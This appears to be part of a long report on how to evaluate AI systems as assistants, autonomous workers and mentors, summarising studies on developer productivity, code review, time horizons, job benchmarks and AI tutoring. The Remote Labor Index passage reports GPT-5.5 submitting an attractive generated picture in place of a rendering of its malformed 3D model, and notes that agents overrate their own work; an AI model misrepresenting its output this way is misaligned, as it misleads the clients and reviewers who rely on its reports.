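Screen recordings suggested that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and reviewing. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output about 9%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues thought the developers' long experience also contributed to the slowdown, because an expert in a large, old project gains less from help and knows many things that nobody has written down.

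The trial used tools from early 2025 that are now badly out of date, so the 19% is no guide to what AI does for developers today. The gap between the measured times and the developers' impressions is the more lasting result. A mentor who says an assistant saves an hour a day may be sincerely wrong, so the evaluator should time the work.

That has become harder as the tools have improved. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and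 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided, which are the tasks on which AI helps most. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

The same thing could happen with any good apprentice, since a bookkeeper used to help won't want to spend four hours on receipts just so the evaluator can measure *T*. METR is considering fixed tasks, shorter experiments with better pay, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Fixed tasks seem best for an apprenticeship, because the mentor can't withhold any. The evaluator could also measure *T* before the assistant arrives.

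Some developers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. For a mentor, the test should measure attention rather than elapsed time. If the assistant works for three hours while the bookkeeper serves customers, those hours require none of the bookkeeper's attention.

Questionnaires are a cheaper alternative. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of the work produced, because someone with AI may take on different tasks as well as finish the old ones sooner. It called surveys useful but flawed because people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities, a concern the first trial supports.

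### When review can't keep up

A mentor's supervision time can fall because the assistant has improved, or because the mentor has too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

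The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Because developers chose when and how much to use AI, He and colleagues couldn't determine exactly how much of the increase it caused. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The pull requests had also grown larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

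The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. This is what happened to the reviews:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

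Human time per change kept falling, but this alone does not show that the assistants needed less supervision. They may have partly earned the reviewers' trust, because the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. But this is a coarse test of quality. It misses defects that nobody has found yet and code that works today but will be difficult to maintain. He and colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

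Evidence from open-source projects gives some reason for concern about light supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who agreed to share them. The users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. About 59% of the agents' code remained in the users' finished changes.

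That share was higher, at 65%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the finished code. Baumann and colleagues warn that this could mean either better work or less careful users. A security scanner found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in those sessions as in sessions where people wrote all the code. People may use agents for different kinds of projects, so the comparison doesn't prove that lighter supervision caused the difference, but it suggests that an accepted change isn't necessarily a good one. In an apprenticeship, the evaluator could plant a few known errors in the assistant's work and count how many the mentor catches. If the mentor misses most of them, the evaluator can learn very little about the assistant from low supervision times.

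### Scoring the person and the AI together

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose making joint work a standard way to test AI. In a "centaur evaluation", a person and an AI solve a task together and receive one score. The design has to specify who the people are, what training they get, what they and the AI can see and do, and how scoring works, including limits on time and computing.

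Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* writes the result as a production function, the formula economists use for how inputs such as machinery and labour turn into output:

*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the performance of the team with AI model *i*, *K* is the amount of computing and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person working alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI working alone. An evaluator can also calculate how much an extra minute of human time improves performance. Suppose a bookkeeper and an assistant get 85% of entries right with 10 minutes of the bookkeeper's time, 95% with 20 minutes and 96% with 30. Between 10 and 20 minutes, each extra minute adds a percentage point. After that, each adds a tenth of a point, and the bookkeeper's time may be better spent on other work.

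*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to test joint work, which is that benchmarks steer development. It argues that if researchers celebrate only systems that beat people without human help, companies will build replacements for workers and neglect skills such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty. The paper cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI as accurate as possible could leave the human–AI team worse off, because people found it harder to predict when the more complex system would be wrong. In such cases, a fixed battery that tested the AI alone would pick the worse teammate.

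Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting by testing four groups on real software problems: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand work to the AI and review it later. They would record speed, quality, and how often people rightly accept or overrule the AI. The last two groups correspond to different ways of mentoring an apprentice. Comparing them would show whether a bookkeeper, for example, should work alongside the assistant or check its work at the end of the week.

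Human participants are expensive and vary in skill, so Kulveit and colleagues would screen systems with ordinary benchmarks, refine them with simulated users, and test only those close to release with real people. Wu and colleagues' artificial user shows that the middle step is feasible. But simulated users probably don't reproduce human tiredness and bias well. For example, a simulated bookkeeper who never gets bored would give a misleading estimate of how often a real one misses an error in the 200th entry.

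### Who did the work?

A joint score doesn't show who did the work. An outstanding bookkeeper with a useless assistant may produce perfect accounts, and so may a beginner with an excellent one. This matters more to anyone judging how close the assistant is to human level than to the shop's owner, who wants good accounts.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer by testing the same kinds of programming problems under four conditions. Forty-five student and graduate programmers worked on some problems alone and others with an AI assistant. The AI also worked alone and, in the fourth condition, with a researcher who fixed only procedural faults and gave no hints. The table shows the share of problems solved completely with Claude Sonnet 4, the standard model in all the AI conditions.

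| Condition | Solved |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| AI with procedural faults fixed | 2.89% |
| Person alone | 18.89% |
| Person with AI | 31.11% |

Adding the AI to the person raised the score by about 12 percentage points, and adding the person to the AI raised it by about 30. These contributions total about 42 points, more than the team's whole score of 31, because some problems needed both partners and are counted in both contributions. One rule for dividing the credit, the Shapley value from game theory, averages the score each partner gets alone with the points it adds to the other's score. It gives the AI about 6 points and the person about 25. This division is consistent, but it is a convention and can't show who had the decisive idea on a given problem.

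The numbers also depend on when the test was run and which problems it used. Luo and colleagues accepted a type of problem only if the AI models of mid-2025 almost always failed at it, so the design ensured that the AI would score very low when working alone. Current models are much stronger and might solve many of the problems unaided. The person's contribution would then shrink even though the person had not changed.

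Counting who wrote each line doesn't show how much the person and the assistant each contributed, either. Baumann and colleagues attributed each line of finished code to a person or an agent, and found that agents wrote 55% of the lines on average. In a quarter of sessions people wrote every line, but the agent may have explained the existing code to them first. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach because the AI proposed it. Conversely, a mentor who writes a careful two-page brief has done some of the hardest thinking before the assistant starts, so the evaluator should count the time spent on the brief as supervision.

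For an apprenticeship, the most useful comparison is between the same mentor's results with and without the assistant on similar tasks. Haupt and Brynjolfsson also suggest having many people do a task with different AI models, which would help show whether good results come from the assistant or the mentor. Some people are better at working with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues consider measuring that skill an urgent first step. The evaluator will need enough mentors and suitable statistics to account for these differences.

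The evaluator can also reduce the mentor's time in stages and watch the quality of the work. If the accounts get much worse when the bookkeeper's 30 minutes a week are cut to 10, the bookkeeper was doing something essential, even if it was only making a few short remarks. If the accounts stay just as good as *L* approaches zero, the assistant was already doing the job.

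## The autonomous worker stage: testing whole jobs

At the autonomous worker stage, a system does a job alone for days or longer, decides when to ask for help, and reports back for review and new tasks. The apprentice bookkeeper now has to find its own mistakes or leave them for the owner's monthly review, unlike an assistant such as OpenAI's research intern.

### Tasks, sequences and jobs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a task as a coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily split up and do in parallel. By this definition, 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, and sorting 1,000 receipts is a series of short tasks. But finding out why the accounts are £300 short may be one long task, because each explanation the bookkeeper rules out changes where to look next.

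Holding a job involves both, as well as noticing what needs doing without being asked. A worker also has to work with the results of its earlier choices. If the bookkeeper sets up a confusing filing system in January, it will still be using that system in June.

Success rates on separate tasks therefore don't directly predict success at a job. A system that sorts 99% of receipts correctly will misfile about ten in every 1,000. If it finds those ten when it checks the accounts against the bank statement, the owner loses nothing. A system that sorts 99.5% correctly but never checks may keep worse books.

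Evaluators can score a system's requests for help with two figures. Suppose that 20 matters in a month need the owner's decision, and the system raises 30, including 15 of those 20. It has raised 75% of the matters it should have, and half of its questions were unnecessary. The evaluator needs both figures because a system could raise every necessary matter by asking about every payment.

How often the system should ask depends on how much time unnecessary questions and missed decisions take up. If an unnecessary question takes the owner 2 minutes and a missed decision causes 2 hours of trouble, the 15 unnecessary questions take half an hour and the 5 missed decisions cause 10 hours of trouble, so this system should ask more often. The evaluator should also compare the system's reports with its logs and finished work, because between reviews the owner knows only what the system reports.

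### Three proposals for testing a worker

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". As quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, the test requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The measure of progress would be the fraction of jobs machines could do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides list sample occupations, including meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, considers this test more demanding than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree.

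Nilsson called for educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each occupation. The idea is close to Forbus's apprentice. The score is easy to understand, but it depends on how one counts. A machine that did only 90% of the work in every occupation would score zero. Counting occupations also gives a rare trade as much weight as one that employs millions.

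In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) described just two jobs, in much more detail. In one, a robot cares for an ageing man in his home, perhaps for ten or twenty years. It has to tell relatives from strangers, understand his roundabout phrases as he starts to forget words, and judge when to help him and when to encourage him to do things himself. If he wets the bed and asks the robot not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep the secret. It also manages its own charging, maintenance and software upgrades.

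The companion example is a planner without a body that designs a dialysis ward. Brooks stipulates that nobody has ever built such a ward, so the system has no examples to copy. The planner has to know enough about people to think of things the client's instructions don't mention, such as visitors getting bored in waiting rooms or bad traffic making several patients late at once. It then has to defend its design to insurers and to managers who want to cut costs.

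Brooks gives no simple pass mark. People would have to challenge either system for many years to find out whether it was good, just as no one earns a PhD by passing a single multiple-choice exam. That is realistic, but few developers could wait that long. Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that people often design new things badly at first and improve them later. A planner whose first ward worked perfectly might therefore be superhuman. A fairer standard would be what a good team of human planners achieves on its first attempt.

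Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test takes days instead of years. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes giving the test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

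| | Nilsson's employment test | Brooks's care robot and ward planner | Ng's Turing-AGI Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Systems learn jobs through teaching | Broad starting knowledge, then learning about one home or hospital | A training period within the test |
| Length | Not specified | Many years | Several days |
| Judge | Not specified | People who keep challenging the system | The person who designs the work |
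| Pass mark | None; the score is the share of jobs done acceptably | None; the aim is to match a person in the same role | As good as a skilled person |

Ng's test compresses the student, assistant and autonomous worker stages into one trial, which has three advantages. A developer can't train a model for a job that the judge hasn't announced, a professional can take the same test for comparison, and the trial is short enough to finish before the developer replaces the model. Ng would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because that would deflate exaggerated claims about AGI.

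A single verdict covers several abilities, so a failure is hard to diagnose. A system that handles calls badly may have learned little from the training, made no use of the feedback, or learned the job and lost track of it by the third day. Because feedback is constant, the system never has to work unsupervised. The comparison also depends on which professional is chosen, since an experienced operator has a large advantage over someone who learned the job that morning. A judge could learn more about the separate abilities by testing the subject straight after training, giving no feedback on the last two days, and repeating the work a month later.

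### METR's time horizon

None of these three proposals has produced a running series of results. METR's time horizon has produced one, though it covers tasks rather than whole jobs. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

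To estimate it, METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the 50% horizon, so the formula gives one half when they are equal. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, so the log-odds of success fall by β each time the natural logarithm of *t* rises by 1.

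Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the slope is 1. For an 80% chance of success, *t*/*h* must be a quarter, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) is 0.8, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours. The same curve gives 1 hour 47 minutes at 90% and less than 10 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a shop that wants its payroll right every month would care more about the 99% horizon than the 16-hour one.

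A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

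Horizons have grown faster than even METR's own staff expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already seemed much too conservative by March. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR could then measure.

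In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Date of METR's result | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
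|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | about a working week | – |

METR warns that a horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee, rather than an experienced one, could do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained, with results that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards.

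The long horizons are also the least certain. Before the November update, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR called measurements above that length unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) disclosed that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore better established than AI's current level.

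Equal proportional increases in the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

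METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

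OpenAI, too, reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that extrapolations from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the extrapolations rely on a general index of AI capabilities and employees may save their hardest problems for AI. But gaps this large are strong evidence that success on tidy tasks overstates how well agents handle untidy ones.

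### Would a client accept the work?

Other evaluators use work that people do for pay and ask experts to judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Others in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models first tested, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

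The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has proved much harder. It consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, according to Epoch AI. Together, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

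UNU's *Beyond the Hype* reported that the best agent in 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.1% and GPT-5 with 1.7%. For three newer models, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The record rose from 6 projects to 38 in less than a year. Part of the rise probably comes from better software around the models. Each agent had a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work because agents tended to overrate their own output.

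Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative as agents produce more work that evaluators could reasonably disagree about.

These tests still need human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Checking a 3D design requires inspecting it in professional software, and AI judges are weak at this for the same reason that AI workers are. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering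 of it, so a judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the flaws.

Agents' success rate on the index isn't lower for projects that take people longer. Current agents still can't do some jobs that people finish quickly, such as transcribing music, but they need only minutes for some coding that would take a person hours. How long a job takes a person is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across such varied work, and the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons from it.

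In software projects, the maintainer makes the client's decision by choosing whether to merge a change, that is, accept it into the shared code. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. A maintainer may reject working code if nobody else will be able to understand it later. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic checks.

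In all of these tests, the AI is still given the assignment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. An employee standard is the right one for this stage, although one small organisation's work can't represent every job.

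### Staying in the job

Forbus and Hinrichs (2017) defined longevity as performing successfully while continuing to learn for weeks, months and years. They thought the most promising way to achieve it was for a system to build solid models of its own reasoning and learning. A long time horizon isn't evidence of longevity, because an agent may do a person's week of work in a day and then start the next task without retaining anything it learned.

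*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests persistence more directly by having an agent run a simulated vending machine business. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are simple, but the agent has to keep doing them for a very long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's context window filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

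The models in that experiment are far behind current ones, but the variation between runs is a good reason to repeat any long test. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into giving discounts. Real customers find weaknesses that a simulation's designer may not have thought of, though a live test can also harm outsiders.

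Engineers have met part of the 2017 challenge. Agents can work for many hours without losing track of the task, and they can use stored notes to retain what they learn between sessions. Learning for months without becoming less accurate is harder, and there is little evidence that agents can do it. In experiments by Asawa and colleagues, systems held on to early mistakes within a few dozen problems. An AI bookkeeper that did the same could repeat a misunderstanding from its first week throughout a year's accounts.

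Frequent new models add a difficulty that Companions didn't have. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, an AI bookkeeper that always used the latest version would change models four times in its first year. It would keep its notes through each change, but the new model might interpret them differently. An evaluator could test this by replacing the model halfway through a trial and comparing the accounts before and after.

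Simulation can shorten the wait. The evaluator might give the bookkeeper a year of invented transactions in a week, with a change in the tax rules in June and a dishonest supplier in October, then check whether its records stayed consistent and whether it stopped applying the old tax rule. The simulation couldn't show whether the owner would still want to work with it after a real year. Brooks's robot would need that kind of success in the old man's home.

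## The mentor stage: testing how much others learn

At the mentor stage, the system helps others become more capable, and the evaluator tests the learners. For example, if an AI bookkeeper has trained a clerk, the evaluator might switch the system off, give the clerk a box of receipts, and see how well the clerk handles them. The learner may also be another AI system.

The test of a mentor is what the clerk can still do after the help ends. A clear explanation isn't evidence of teaching, because the clerk may follow every word about depreciation and forget it within days. High ratings from the clerk aren't evidence either, because people like a patient mentor but may also like one that does the hard entries for them. Explanations and ratings can help an evaluator work out why a mentor succeeds or fails.

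### A fair test of a mentor

A clerk who improves over a month with an AI mentor might have improved anyway through practice. The evaluator therefore assigns trainees at random to an AI mentor, a human mentor or ordinary materials such as a handbook, so that the keenest trainees don't all choose the same mentor. Everyone gets the same amount of time and then takes the same test without help, preferably after a delay. The markers don't know who taught whom. Comparing the AI's trainees with the other two groups shows whether the AI improves on ordinary materials and whether it teaches as well as a person.

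Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is Cohen's *d* applied to the difference between two groups:

*d* = (mean of the mentored group − mean of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average trainee from the middle of the comparison group to a score higher than about 58% of that group.

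Suppose that 300 trainee clerks take part, 100 in each group, and that the standard deviation is 20 points on both occasions.

| Group | Practice, with any help available | Two weeks later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| AI mentor | 85% | 62% |
| Human mentor | 75% | 70% |
| Handbook | 60% | 62% |

During practice, the AI mentor's effect compared with the handbook is (85 − 60)/20, or 1.25, and the human mentor's is 0.75. On the later test, the AI mentor's effect is zero and the human mentor's is 0.4. An evaluator who looked only at practice scores would choose the AI mentor, although its trainees learned no more than those who used the handbook.

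Groups of 100 leave a margin of error of nearly 0.3 around each effect, so the AI mentor might still have a modest benefit. The evaluator would need about 390 trainees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Few employers have that many, and most of the large trials so far come from schools and universities.

### When help replaces effort

Something similar happened in a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), who divided roughly 1,000 Turkish high-school students into three groups for maths practice. One group could use GPT-4 freely, another used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and the third had no AI. The US broadcaster KQED reported that students with the unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems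 and scored about the same on the test as those who had practised without AI.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts these test results to effect sizes of −0.19 for the unrestricted chatbot and −0.01 for the hint-giving one. The 17% is a share of the comparison group's score, equal to only about 5 points out of 100.

Their own experiment had a better result. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use ChatGPT. On a test without help straight afterwards, the students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, an effect size of 0.21. The lead in points nearly halved while the effect size fell by only a quarter, because scores on the second test were less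 spread out. An evaluator measuring how much learning lasts should therefore report both the lead in points and the effect size.

Judging by the conversation logs, the two trials may differ because of how students used the AI. Most students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The 9% who had it write for them produced first essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the group without AI, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were slightly worse than that group's. These students chose to work that way and were few, so the comparison is weak by itself. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor, and in four of the six, the steering raised later test scores.

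The studies of people at work that they summarise are more worrying for apprenticeships. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without it. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, the people a mentor is supposed to help.

Contractor and Reyes calculate that 14 earlier experiments with students had an average effect of 0.19 on tests taken without AI. But *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of AI in mathematics learning, includes studies with effects as far apart as −0.40 and 1.62, so an evaluator can't infer from the average whether a particular system will be a good mentor.

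### AI tutors compared with human teachers

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor against a demanding baseline, a Harvard physics course in which students already worked on problems in class and received feedback from the lecturer. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes the design as a randomised crossover, meaning that each student experienced both kinds of teaching in random order. According to KQED, the AI tutor used the same activities as the class and the feedback notes Kestin had planned to deliver there, and it encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

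Students learned more in the AI sessions. Kelly Miller, who helped run the trial, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that this was "shocking" because the course was already very well taught. Since the content was the same, the result is good evidence that the AI tutor delivered it well, but weaker evidence that the AI could have planned the lesson, because an experienced physicist had supplied the activities and notes. The test measured immediate gains, not how much the students remembered at the end of term.

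General-purpose models need less preparation than that. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much students learned from an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an admissions exam for US graduate schools. The 2,383 participants messaged an AI tutor, spoke to a human expert on a video call, or watched educational videos on an unrelated subject. The 13 AI tutors planned the lessons themselves, using only basic instructions and the student's mistakes on a first test. Everyone then took a second test with new questions and no help.

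Students with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, an effect size of about 0.38. They finished 0.6 points behind students with human tutors, a difference that could be due to chance. But no group spent the hour on practice questions alone, so part of the improvement may have come from the practice rather than the tutoring. Students were again tested immediately afterward, and the company that ran the study, Handshake AI, also paid for it.

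To test whether experts can recognise a good tutor, Northcutt and colleagues also asked 51 human tutors to compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. The experts favoured Anthropic's models, yet some models they ranked low produced learning gains as large as those from human tutors. Fast replies may partly explain these gains, since students who waited less sent more messages and solved more practice problems in the mathematics sessions. This link is only a correlation. Still, the mismatch between expert ratings and learning gains is a strong reason to test the students.

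The cheapest tutor, Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, compared with a typical $75 an hour for a person. Its results counted as equivalent to the human tutors', meaning within a margin of about 4 points. The published costs imply that Gemma's students gained about 13 points on average and the human tutors' students nearly 16. An employer could reasonably prefer Gemma for its price, but that wouldn't show that it teaches as well as a person.

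### When the AI teaches through a person

Many trials test a person and an AI together. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

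| Share of pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat hints by 26 points on the question the pupil had just discussed, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. How well pupils do right after getting help is again a poor guide to what they can do alone. LearnLM beat human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, which looks promising, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

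The supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed. They most often made changes to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had lost patience. A trial without supervisors might therefore have gone worse. An evaluator testing the AI as a mentor on its own would have to remove the supervisors, at least for learners who could safely do without them.

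An AI can advise the teacher instead of drafting messages for approval. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 783 online maths tutors a tool that suggested replies when a student made a mistake. Students whose tutors had the tool passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time, compared with 62% for other students. The gain was largest for students of the lowest-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%. Students rated their tutors about the same with or without the tool. Year-end test scores did not improve significantly, but students moved between tutors with and without the tool, which made an improvement hard to detect.

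The tutors in this trial are learners too. The tool may have taught them to ask better questions or just supplied the questions. Switching it off for the last few weeks would show which, but Wang and colleagues leave this to future research. Three of the five supervisors interviewed in the LearnLM trial said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the model's drafts, which is encouraging but only their own impression.

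### Whole courses

An hour of tutoring is short compared with an apprenticeship, but some of the 2026 trials lasted much longer. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Over eight weeks, teachers in the AI classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons, and the effect on a later test was 0.26. In *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) planned for the same teachers to teach both kinds of class. That rules out better teachers in the AI classes as an explanation. But a teacher who learned a good explanation from Gemini could also use it in the other class, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

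In the largest of these trials, instructors designed the AI's role. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They randomly assigned classes to start using AI at once or wait a term. Instructors built practice tools, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays in which students interviewed an invented client. On exams without AI, the effect was 0.32 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student above about 63% of the comparison group.

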